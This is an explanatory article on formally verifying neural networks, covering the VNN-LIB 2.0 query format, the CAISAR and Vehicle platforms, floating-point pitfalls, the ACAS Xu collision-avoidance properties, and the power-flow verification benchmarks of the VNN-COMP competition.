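Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its theoretical foundations in May 2026. The main addition is that a query can involve several networks. Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace a large cruise-control network with a small one and requires that their outputs never differ by more than 0.5. After a line with the version number, the query would read:

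```
(declare-network large
  (declare-input X float32 [3])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network small
  (declare-input U float32 [3])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -50.0) (<= X[1] 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 0.0) (<= X[2] 150.0)))
(assert (and (== X[0] U[0]) (== X[1] U[1]) (== X[2] U[2])))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.5) (> (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.5)))
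```

The declarations name each network's inputs and outputs and specify their number type and shape. The equalities give both networks the same three input values, and the last line requires their outputs to differ by more than 0.5 in either direction.

Under version 1.0, the manufacturer would have had to merge the two networks into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a file that nobody deploys. When a rule compares two inputs to the same network, merging also hides the fact that both parts are identical. Version 2.0 lets users declare one network "equal-to" another if both refer to the same model file, or "isomorphic-to" another if they have the same structure but different weights, for example before and after retraining. The verifier can then reuse bounds computed for one network when it analyses the other.

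A query can also refer to hidden values, which a network computes between its input and its output. This helps when a rule concerns the code that an encoder passes to a decoder within the network. It is less useful for most knowledge constraints, because people rarely know what a hidden value stands for.

Both sides of a comparison in VNN-LIB must have the same number type. The standard allows no conversion between types, even a safe one such as float16 to float32. One network in the paper takes an image and ten other numbers as float32 and returns the corners of a box as int16. A rule that compares a corner with one of those ten numbers is not well formed, so someone would have to build the conversion into the network.

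Version 2.0 also has a formal semantics, an exact definition of the mathematical question that each query asks. Given the model files, a query is satisfiable if

there is an input assignment X for which all the assertions are true,

where the networks compute every hidden value and output from X. Roy and colleagues wrote the complete standard in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs. This showed that the grammar, the type rules and the definition of meaning fit together. It did not show that any verifier answers queries correctly, but it gave developers a definition against which they could prove this.

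The definition of VNN-LIB is still incomplete because it depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics. A working group began defining semantics for part of ONNX in 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any model format must supply, including its number types and the function each model computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. A query has a complete meaning only when someone fills in the list for a particular version of ONNX. With this arrangement, a new ONNX release does not require a new version of VNN-LIB.

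### Which verifiers accept version 2.0

Roy and colleagues write that the teams behind several leading verifiers, which they do not name, have committed to supporting version 2.0. They also announced that the 2026 competition would include benchmarks in the new format. The VNN-COMP programme for a January 2026 tutorial lists both versions. Daggitt planned to have a team of students offer upgrades to existing tools.

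A tool can support VNN-LIB 2.0 without handling multiple networks, hidden values or non-linear arithmetic, as long as it reports what it supports when queried. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports by installing each registered tool and running its "supports" command. Users can then search for a verifier by the arithmetic and network operations they need. This is a better guide than a general claim of compatibility, because a rule about two networks needs a tool that supports multiple networks.

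*VNN-LIB Python*, a software library for the updated format, lets older tools read new queries by rewriting them in the form that earlier competitions used. This works only for queries that the earlier form can express.

### Rules that version 2.0 cannot state

A condition in VNN-LIB compares two expressions with <, ≤, >, ≥, = or ≠, and an expression can contain constants, network values, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Conditions can be combined with "and" and "or". The language has no "not", but none is needed because each comparison has an opposite.

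It also has no trigonometric functions, which leaves the frictionless pendulum only half covered. In suitable units, its energy is

½ω² − cos θ,

where ω is the angular velocity and θ the angle. The language can express the square as ω times ω but not the cosine. A user could replace cos θ with 1 − θ²/2, which for angles up to half a radian is too low by at most 0.0027. If a verifier proves that the approximate energy changes by no more than some tolerance t, the true energy changes by no more than t + 0.0027, provided that the angle stays in that range before and after the step. The query then contains products of variables, so it needs one of the tools that support non-linear arithmetic.

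Every VNN-LIB query tests whether an input exists that satisfies its constraints, and it cannot nest a "for all" inside that "exists". Suppose the rule is that for every patient, at least one available treatment must bring the predicted risk below 10%. A counterexample is a patient for whom every treatment leaves the risk at 10% or more. With three treatments, the query can declare the network three times, give each copy the same patient and a different treatment, and require all three risks to be at least 10%. If the treatment is a dose that can take any value in a range, no finite number of copies can cover every dose.

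VNN-LIB has no temporal operators such as "always" and "until", so a rule over time needs a separate copy of the network for each time step. It also has no terms for concepts such as "pedestrian". The closest substitute is to declare a second network and let one of its outputs represent the concept.

The files also become long because neither version has a loop or a way to constrain a whole image at once. A query about VGG16 needs bounds for each of its 150,528 input values. Such a file is easy to generate with a program but very hard to check by reading.

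### Adding the constraint to the network

When the format cannot express a condition, people often build the condition into the network, as in LinearizeNN, a benchmark that Arjomandbigdeli and Bak contributed to the competition. Its network steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The original controller works from camera images, but the benchmark puts an image generator in front of it, so the combined network needs only four input numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings.

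The designers had approximated this controller f by several linear functions, each for one region of inputs. They wanted to prove that in each region the controller stays within a fixed error band around its approximation:

A·x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U.

Here A and b define the linear function, and L and U are the lower and upper limits of the error. The permitted outputs change with the input x, and the designers could not state such a condition because of what they describe as a limitation of VNN-LIB. They therefore added a connection that copies the input to the end of the network, followed by a linear layer that computes

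g(x) = f(x) − A·x − b.

The rule then requires g(x) to lie between two fixed numbers, L and U. Any verifier that can read the enlarged network can check this.

The two-unit network from the first section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), needs only a small addition to check the rule f(x) ≤ x for x between 0 and 1. The network carries x through to the end, where one more layer computes g(x) = f(x) − x. The query is whether any input in this range gives g(x) > 0. None does, because on this range g(x) equals −ReLU(x − 0.5), which is never positive. The extra layer is unnecessary in VNN-LIB 2.0, whose grammar allows inputs and outputs in the same inequality.

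Extra layers in the neural network can also supply functions that VNN-LIB lacks. One benchmark about power grids puts its sine and cosine calculations inside the neural network. α,β-CROWN can compute bounds for trigonometric functions in a network, so in this case the language was more limited than the verifier.

Afzal and colleagues added their layers for the opposite reason: the format could state their conditions, but the verifiers could not handle them. They could have changed the verifiers instead, but the code for some commercial tools is not public, and changing α,β-CROWN requires detailed knowledge of how it works. Standard attacks that search for counterexamples also cannot always handle complicated conditions.

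The proof then covers the enlarged network, so someone has to check that the added layers express the rule correctly and leave the original part unchanged. For LinearizeNN, this means checking one copy and one linear formula. Other adaptations change the system more. In a benchmark about database indexes, the original system contained several small networks, and the output of the first decided which one ran next. The benchmark's designers found this switch inconvenient or impossible to verify, so they trained a single larger network to replace the whole system, and a proof about that network doesn't guarantee anything about the original.

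### CAISAR

The platform CAISAR, by Alberti and colleagues, automates much of this work. Users write rules in WhyML, the language of an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. WhyML has "for all" and "exists", lets users define their own functions, and can load networks and datasets by file name. A single WhyML rule can require every element of a vector to lie between 0 and 1, whereas VNN-LIB needs a separate bound for every pixel.

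One example requires the first outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for every list of five inputs between 0 and 1. The rule takes nine lines. To check a rule like this, CAISAR automates the extra-layer workaround that is otherwise done by hand. It converts the networks into graphs of basic operations and moves parts of the rule into the graph. It can join the two networks and subtract one output from the other, so the verifier only has to check that a single output lies between −0.125 and 0.125.

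CAISAR can send the resulting queries to nine verification tools, including the winners of the competition, without changing the tools. It can also translate support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into the same graphs, so that verifiers designed for neural networks can check these models too. With ten classes, a support vector machine makes 45 pairwise comparisons and counts how often each class wins. CAISAR expresses both steps as graph operations.

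### Vehicle

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, addresses a different difficulty with a language for people who want to prove something about a whole system in which a network is only one part. Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25 metres. If the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time, the car must never leave the road.

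The proof has three parts. First, they proved in Agda that the car stays on the road with any controller that satisfies a certain condition. The condition applies when the current reading r and the previous reading p are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, which allows for three metres of road and the sensor error. The controller's output y, a change in sideways velocity, must then satisfy

|y + 2r − p| < 1.25.

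The second part is to use a verifier to prove that the trained network satisfies a corresponding condition on its raw inputs and outputs. The third is to show that this condition implies the condition in metres. Neither proof assistants nor verifiers are well suited to the third part, and Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for it the embedding gap.

In the example, the network does not receive metres. The software rescales readings between −4 and 4 to inputs between 0 and 1 by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If x0 and x1 are the rescaled current and previous readings, then r = 8·x0 − 4 and p = 8·x1 − 4, so 2r − p equals 16·x0 − 8·x1 − 4. The network breaks the rule if

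16·x0 − 8·x1 + y ≤ 2.75 or 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y ≥ 5.25.

Vehicle does this conversion itself and turns each alternative into a query for the verifier Marabou. If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies the condition. The user writes only the rule in metres and the rescaling function, and an expert on cars can read both without knowing about neural networks. For more complicated rules, the compiler removes the variables in metres by solving equations for them and combining inequalities.

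Vehicle then uses the query results to reconstruct whether the original rule holds, along with any counterexamples, according to its manual page *Verifying a specification*. It can also export the verified rule to Agda, which completes the proof about the car, and turn the same rule into a penalty for training the network.

Both platforms depend on the verifiers below them. A rule can be correct in Vehicle's language but have no translation that a given verifier accepts, and the compiler then returns an error. A platform can also support fewer verifiers than the competition includes. According to *Verifier Backends*, Vehicle's developers rejected α,β-CROWN in April 2023 because it had limited compatibility and no numbered releases.

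### Input preprocessing

The car also shows how much can go wrong when a person writes the query by hand. Suppose an engineer rescales the input limits correctly but forgets to rescale the readings in the output condition. The verifier would then check

|y + 2·x0 − x1| < 1.25.

A network that computes y = x1 − 2·x0 satisfies this everywhere, so a verifier would correctly return "holds". But when both readings are 3.25 metres, the network returns about −0.9. The real condition requires a value between −4.5 and −2, so the controller corrects too weakly at the edge of the road.

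Version 2.0 has no separate place for preprocessing, so its queries can contain the same mistake. Vehicle avoids the mistake as long as the rescaling function in the specification matches the one in the car. If a later software update divides by 10 instead of 8, the old proof no longer applies, even though the query and the network file have not changed. If the preprocessing is a simple calculation, engineers can reduce this risk by making it the first layer of the network, so that the verifier and the running program use the same copy.

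### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A query can also state the rule exactly but assume different arithmetic from the computer's. Computers usually store a network's values as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The common type float32 can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 but not the next one. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts the same number. For an input of 1, it returns 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in float32, because the sum is rounded down. A proof over the real numbers that the output always equals the input would therefore not hold for the program.

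Ordinary networks do not contain such a calculation, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. These errors matter when the proof has little or no margin, or when someone has built a network to exploit them.

VNN-LIB 1.0 gives users no way to specify which arithmetic they mean. In version 2.0, they choose a type for each network. With float32, the verifier must reason about the floating-point numbers the computer uses. With the type "real", it may treat the network as a function on real numbers, and the user accepts that the verdict may be wrong for the running program. Roy and colleagues included this option because many existing verifiers work that way and excluding them would have been impractical. PyRAT's developers, by contrast, say that their tool's bounds remain sound under floating-point rounding.

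Even when a query specifies float32, two computers can return slightly different outputs, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Until ONNX has a formal semantics, a float32 query depends on assumptions about how a particular machine runs the network. For the cruise control, one precaution would be to prove that the acceleration stays below 0.999 instead of 1, if someone can also show that rounding always adds less than 0.001.

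## Aircraft collision avoidance and rules written as inequalities

Aviation engineers have rules for avoiding collisions that are similar to the cruise-control rule, which keeps one output between two numbers. Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, includes a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, which advises turns. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested their verifier on prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, and the yearly competition still uses these networks.

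### The lookup table and the 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table that gives an advisory for each combination of sensor measurements. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried that this was too much for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to replace it. The networks need less than 3 megabytes.

Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder:

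| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder, in feet |
| θ | direction in which the intruder lies, relative to one's own heading, in radians |
| ψ | the intruder's heading relative to one's own, in radians |
| v_own, v_int | the two speeds, in feet per second |
| τ | seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | the previous advisory |

Angles run counter-clockwise from −π to π, so a positive θ means that the intruder is on the left.

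Only the first five quantities are network inputs. To account for the other two, the developers trained a separate network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds, 45 networks in all. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

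Engineers can compare the networks with the table at every entry by running them, but the networks also produce outputs for every input between the entries. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that no number of such tests can rule out errors between the tested points.

### From a pilot's rule to a query

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Three of them show the range:

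- Property 1: if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. The conditions are ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60.
- Property 3: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards one's own aircraft, the advisory is not "clear of conflict".
- Property 5: if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right". The distance is 250 to 400 feet and θ is between 0.2 and 0.4, with further limits on the heading and speeds.

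A pilot might put property 3 as "never tell me it's clear when someone is coming straight at me". To make this a query, somebody has to decide what "straight at me" means in numbers. Katz and colleagues chose

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

The intruder is then within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and its heading is within about 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite. They applied the rule to 42 of the 45 networks. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so a counterexample is an encounter in which it does. With X0 to X4 for the five inputs and Y0 for the score of "clear of conflict", the query in VNN-LIB 1.0 would be:

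```
(assert (and (>= X0 1500.0) (<= X0 1800.0)))
(assert (and (>= X1 -0.06) (<= X1 0.06)))
(assert (and (>= X2 3.10) (<= X2 3.141592)))
(assert (and (>= X3 980.0) (<= X3 1200.0)))
(assert (and (>= X4 960.0) (<= X4 1200.0)))
(assert (and (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2) (<= Y0 Y3) (<= Y0 Y4)))
```

The missing upper limits come from the ranges in the other properties. Every line of the query is linear, and the lines are joined only by "and", a form any verifier can read. Property 5 is only slightly harder. Its last line needs an "or" because a counterexample is any encounter in which at least one of the other four scores is no higher than the score for "strong right".

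However, a proof of property 3 covers only half of the near-opposite headings. Headings jump from π to −π at the exact opposite of one's own, so an intruder two degrees off on one side has ψ = 3.11, and one two degrees off on the other side has ψ = −3.11. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 includes only the first, although no pilot would distinguish between them.

### The 2017 results

General-purpose solvers performed poorly on these networks. Katz and colleagues tested four SMT solvers and the optimiser Gurobi on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Two of the SMT solvers solved none, the other two solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in under two minutes.

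The ten properties took much longer. The times below are totals over all the networks that Reluplex settled.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Head-on intruder: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
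| 4. Slower aircraft ahead, same heading: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Same, after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
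| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The two violated properties had different explanations. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Here the rule was wrong, but a verifier reports both kinds of violation in the same way, and only somebody who knows the system can tell them apart.

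### Results under a two-minute limit

The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 cases. In 2025 the limit was 116 seconds per case. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, settled every case, each with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT left one case unsettled and CORA left three. nnenum took less than two seconds on several cases, whereas Reluplex in 2017 had averaged 2.7 hours per network on property 1. Part of this gain comes from hardware, because nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors.

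The totals are consistent with the earlier results. Reluplex had settled 166 cases, with 130 proofs and 36 violations. If all those verdicts were right, the remaining 20 cases must have produced 9 proofs and 11 violations. Reluplex had timed out on 5of those 20, and the other 15 are combinations of property and network that Katz and colleagues had left out.

Some of the new counterexamples may not be faults. Katz and colleagues did not apply properties 3 and 4 to the three networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft were at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. They give no reason, but "clear of conflict" could well be the right advisory when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. The competition applies both properties to these networks, which is reasonable for comparing tools but not for judging the networks.

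### Why verification works here

Because the networks have only five inputs, a verifier can split the input range itself and soon reach pieces small enough for tight bounds. The networks are also small, with about 13,000 parameters compared with 138 million in VGG16. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLU units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off. Even property 6, the slowest proof on a single network, took about 550,000 splits, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 conceivable on-off patterns.

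The inputs are also physical quantities, such as distances and angles, so an expert can write rules about them directly, which is impossible with pixels. These rules need only limits on single inputs and comparisons between scores, both of which are linear.

How hard a proof is depends more on the input region than on whether the property is a rule or local robustness. Katz and colleagues also checked robustness around five arbitrary points in one of the networks, and one proof at the largest radius took four hours. Proving Property 3, a rule, took an average of eleven minutes per network.

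### What the proofs establish about safety

The proved regions are mostly small. Property 7 seems to cover the full input range of its network, but it was the only property on which Reluplex timed out. Property 6 covers about 0.05% of that range, and property 3 about one part in 40 million. Property 4 requires ψ to be exactly zero, so it does not cover an intruder whose heading differs by a hundredth of a degree. These figures are more informative here than for image classifiers, because a much larger share of the inputs describes situations that could happen.

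Property 1 concerns some of the less likely encounters, in which the aircraft flies faster than the speed of sound at sea level and the intruder flies no faster than a car in town. It limits only the score for "clear of conflict", so a network could satisfy it and still advise a turn if the turn had a lower score.

The limits in property 3 are even stranger, because the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and are less than a second from meeting at a distance of 1,800 feet. Even an immediate strong turn would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the networks do not give an absurd answer in the last second, but leaves open whether they give a useful answer early enough.

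None of the other properties fills this gap either. Suppose the same two aircraft are 20,000 feet apart, about ten seconds from meeting, and already at the same altitude (τ = 0). A turn would still help, but none of the ten properties requires one, so a network could answer "clear of conflict" and satisfy the whole list. Katz and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and a verifier cannot check whether it is, because it checks only the rules that people have written.

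Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on the advisory, how the aircraft respond to it, what the intruder does, and which advisories follow. Other researchers had already analysed a lookup-table version of ACAS X to find regions in which collisions cannot occur. Katz and colleagues suggested combining that analysis with their own to show that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions, but they had not done so. Such a proof must cover the system's behaviour over time, as researchers have tried to do for VerticalCAS, a related system that advises climbs and descents.

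The software around the networks needs its own checks. It has to choose the right network for the current τ and previous advisory, and a proof about one network does not rule out a mistake in that choice.

### How far to trust a verdict of "holds"

Unlike a counterexample, a verdict of "holds" comes with no evidence that others can check. Reluplex could in principle have been wrong because it used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues write that these measures increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

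The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. A tool that is more than 93.75% sure of a verdict therefore still gains on average by guessing. SobolBox, a newcomer in 2025, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On the ACAS Xu cases, it incurred one penalty and scored 1,460 points, while the verifier NNV made no mistakes but settled only 110 cases and scored 1,100.

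The organisers also rarely know the right verdict. They count a "holds" verdict as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds one. Two benchmarks avoid this problem because their designers knew the answers in advance.

For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino generated 100 random logical formulas, half of which have a solution, and turned each into a small network. The construction comes from the proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is hard in the worst case. A clause such as "a or b or not c" becomes

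1 − ReLU(c − a − b),

which is 0 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 1 for every other combination of zeros and ones. A second output is positive if any input is not a zero or a one, and the query excludes such inputs. A counterexample then exists exactly when the formula has a solution. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA gave the right verdict on all 100 cases. SobolBox found ten counterexamples and incurred 33 penalties.

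The other benchmark is SoundnessBench, on which NeuralSAT and CORA reported the false proofs mentioned earlier. A perfect result on SAT ReLU evidently does not show that a tool is sound. The false proofs earned points in the official ranking, for which the organisers replayed counterexamples with no tolerance. CORA received 180 points for its 18 false proofs, although it found no counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues write that future competitions may use the known answers to score such cases. α,β-CROWN found every hidden counterexample, but its team had proposed the benchmark and so had a good opportunity to fix the tool first.

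The ACAS Xu verdicts are better supported than most because three tools that use different methods agree on all 186 cases. α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds, nnenum computes the sets of values that each layer can reach, and NeuralSAT adapts the search methods of SMT solvers. Unrelated bugs are unlikely to produce the same wrong verdict, but the tools could still share a mistaken assumption, such as treating floating-point numbers as real numbers.

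A better solution is for the verifier to write a proof that a separate program can check. For a ReLU network, the proof can list the case splits and, for each final case, a way to add up the constraints to reach a contradiction. For the two-unit network from the first section, the proof would contain the two contradictions that the SMT solver found. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, and it does not need to know how the verifier chose its splits, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

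The proofs can be very long. For property 6, which has 550,000 splits, the checker might have to check several hundred thousand contradictions. A proof also needs an exact statement of what it proves, and Roy and colleagues name the lack of a formal semantics in VNN-LIB 1.0 as an obstacle. Katz and colleagues listed checkable proofs as future work in 2017. Several groups have since published methods for producing them, but in 2025 the competition's organisers still described requiring them as a longer-term goal.

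## Power flow and rules written as equations

The rules for ACAS Xu limit a score or compare several scores, so a network can satisfy them by a margin. A rule written as an equation allows no margin. If a model must return exactly 2x, a network that returns 2.000001x breaks the rule at every input except zero, even though it is a close approximation.

Writing an equation as a query is easy. VNN-LIB 2.0, as Roy and colleagues define it, has multiplication and the comparisons "equal" and "not equal". For the rule y = x², a query can therefore search for an input that meets this condition:

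```
(assert (!= Y[0] (* X[0] X[0])))
```

For almost any trained network, such an input exists nearly everywhere, so the counterexample does not help to tell a good network from a bad one. It is more useful to know how far the network misses. People therefore choose a tolerance t and ask the verifier to prove

|y − x²| ≤ t for every x in the range.

This replaces the equation with two inequalities. The tolerance is part of the rule, and someone who knows the domain has to choose it. It is separate from the competition's allowance of 0.0001, which only covers rounding.

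### How small the tolerance can be

Suppose the rule y = x² must hold for x between 0 and 1, and the model is a ReLU network with one input and one output. The network's graph consists of finitely many straight pieces, and a straight line meets a parabola in at most two points. The network therefore violates the rule at all but finitely many inputs in that range, however long its developers train it.

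A short calculation shows by how much. Take a straight piece of width h that runs from a to b, with midpoint m. For the parabola,

a² − 2m² + b² = h²/2,

while for a straight line the same combination of values is zero. If e(x) is the gap between the parabola and the line at x, then e(a) − 2e(m) + e(b) = h²/2. If no gap is larger than t, the left side is at most 4t, so t is at least h²/8. With n pieces between 0 and 1, at least one has a width of 1/n or more, so the network's largest error is at least

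1/(8n²).

For ten pieces, the smallest possible error is 0.00125, which a network can reach if its pieces are equally wide and each lies at the right height. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.001 will therefore correctly refute every ten-piece network. A tolerance of 0.0001 requires at least 36 pieces, and a tolerance of one millionth at least 354. A network with one hidden layer has at most one more piece than it has ReLU units. Deeper networks can have many more, but the number is always finite. A counterexample at a very small tolerance may therefore show only that the network is too small, not that training went wrong.

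Proving a tolerance that the network meets can also be slow. Because x² is curved, a verifier that works with linear bounds has to enclose it between two straight lines, for example a chord above and a tangent below. On an interval of width h, each line is off by up to h²/4. The best ten-piece network has a largest error of 0.00125, so a proof of the tolerance 0.0015 needs bounds that are off by at most 0.00025. Splitting each piece into four equal parts guarantees this, giving 40 intervals. A proof of the tolerance 0.001251 needs bounds that are off by at most 0.000001, and the same calculation gives 500 intervals.

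ReLU units do not have this problem, because each is exactly linear once the verifier has fixed its state. A curved function is not exactly linear on any interval, so branch and bound may never finish if the tolerance equals the network's true worst error.

### The balance equations of a power grid

Grid operators must find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading any equipment. This problem, AC optimal power flow, is slow to solve because its equations are nonlinear, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, warn that these networks, though fast, carry a severe risk of violating the grid's operating constraints.

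The grid consists of buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. The voltage at each bus oscillates, with a magnitude V and an angle θ that describes how far it runs ahead of or behind the others. The active power P that enters the grid at bus i must satisfy

P_i = V_i · Σ_j V_j · (G_ij cos(θ_i − θ_j) + B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j)),

where the sum runs over all buses j, including i itself, and the constants G and B describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work but still takes up capacity on the lines.

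A grid with one line shows how sensitive these equations are. Suppose a lossless line connects a power station to a town and carries 1,000 · sin δ megawatts, where δ is the difference between the two angles in radians. The town needs 200 megawatts, so δ should be about 0.20136. If a model predicts 0.2, the angle is wrong by less than a tenth of a degree, but the predicted flow is 198.7 megawatts, which is 1.3 megawatts too low.

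The balance equation is a law of physics, so a predicted state that violates it cannot occur. If operators apply the predicted settings, the grid will settle into a different state, which also weakens proofs about the other rules. Suppose the line may carry at most 199 megawatts, and the model leaves the town's small generator switched off. The predicted flow of 198.7 megawatts is within the limit, but the actual flow will be 200 megawatts. A certificate for the line limit is therefore reliable only if the margin is larger than the error that the balance tolerance permits.

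### The ml4acopf benchmark

The competition has used ml4acopf, a benchmark about this problem, since at least *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory designed the benchmark, and the report by Kaulen and colleagues includes their description of it.

Each network has two parts. The first is an ordinary ReLU network that takes the active and reactive load on the grid and predicts a solution. The second calculates how much this solution violates the constraints, using sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids (S-shaped functions) that the designers built in with the extra-layer workaround. The networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs.

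The benchmark checks four kinds of constraint:

- Power balance: the net power at each bus equals the sum of the flows in the lines connected to it.
- Thermal limits: the flow on each line stays within its limits, because a line that carries too much power overheats.
- Generation limits: each generator's active and reactive power stays within its range.
- Voltage limits: the voltage magnitude at each bus stays within its range.

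Only the first rule is an equation. For an inequality such as y ≤ u, the violation is ReLU(y − u), which is zero when the rule holds. For an equation whose two sides differ by z, the violation is |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which is zero only when the sides are equal. The verifier has to prove that the worst violation stays below a threshold, so both kinds of rule become upper limits on an output.

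The input set consists of variations around a load profile known to have a valid solution. The designers concede that these variations do not exactly match physical laws. Like the certificates for image classifiers, the proofs are local and do not cover every load the grid may have to serve.

In 2025 the benchmark was in the competition's extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants wanted in the main ranking. By 2026 it had moved to the regular track. It contained 69 cases, with nine networks and an average time limit of ten minutes. The results below come from Ladner and colleagues and leave out one tool that earned only penalties.

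| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 21 |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 0 | 52 |
| NNV | 16 | 3 | 50 |
| n2v | 13 | 3 | 53 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 3 | 66 |

α,β-CROWN had left six cases undecided in 2025, with 58 proofs and five counterexamples. Its strength here comes from a version of branch and bound that also splits curved functions. Vibecheck, which its two developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled almost as many cases. SobolBox had reported 54 proofs in 2025 without a penalty, but its "holds" verdicts are not certificates.

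The tools' results differ more here than on ACAS Xu, where four of the eight tools in the table settled at least 98% of the cases in 2026, partly because many verification methods were developed for ReLU networks. SuperSimple, which uses bound propagation without branch and bound, proved 17 cases, so about a quarter of the benchmark needs no splitting.

### What the thresholds mean for a grid operator

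The designers adjusted the size of the load changes and the permitted violation by testing whether projected gradient descent easily found a counterexample, rather than deriving the thresholds from what a grid can withstand. This standard attack starts from a permitted input, repeatedly changes it in the direction that increases the violation, and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted set. With the random seed the designers provide, their simple version of the attack finds no counterexample in the benchmark.

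Basing thresholds on attack results is sensible for a benchmark, because a case that a simple attack can settle does not test a verifier. But such a threshold reflects roughly what the network achieves, not what an operator needs. Suppose the attack finds imbalances of up to 4 megawatts and the designers set the threshold at 5. A verifier could correctly prove that the imbalance never exceeds 5 megawatts, but the model would still be unsuitable if the operator can tolerate only 2. Conversely, a counterexample at 5.1 megawatts would not endanger a grid that can absorb 10.

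An operator would first choose a threshold, for example from the reserve capacity available to correct errors, and then look for a network that meets it. Without a given threshold, the operator can run the verifier at several values to find the smallest tolerance it can prove. The operator also has to consider the total error, because a tolerance of 1 megawatt at each bus allows a 300-bus grid to be short by 300 megawatts if all the errors have the same sign.

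The six counterexamples show that passing a simple attack is weak evidence of safety. SuperSimple, which also searches with projected gradient descent, found none of them, so someone relying only on its search could have concluded that all 69 cases were safe. SobolBox found three by sampling and optimisation, and the three highest-scoring tools other than NeuralSAT each found six.

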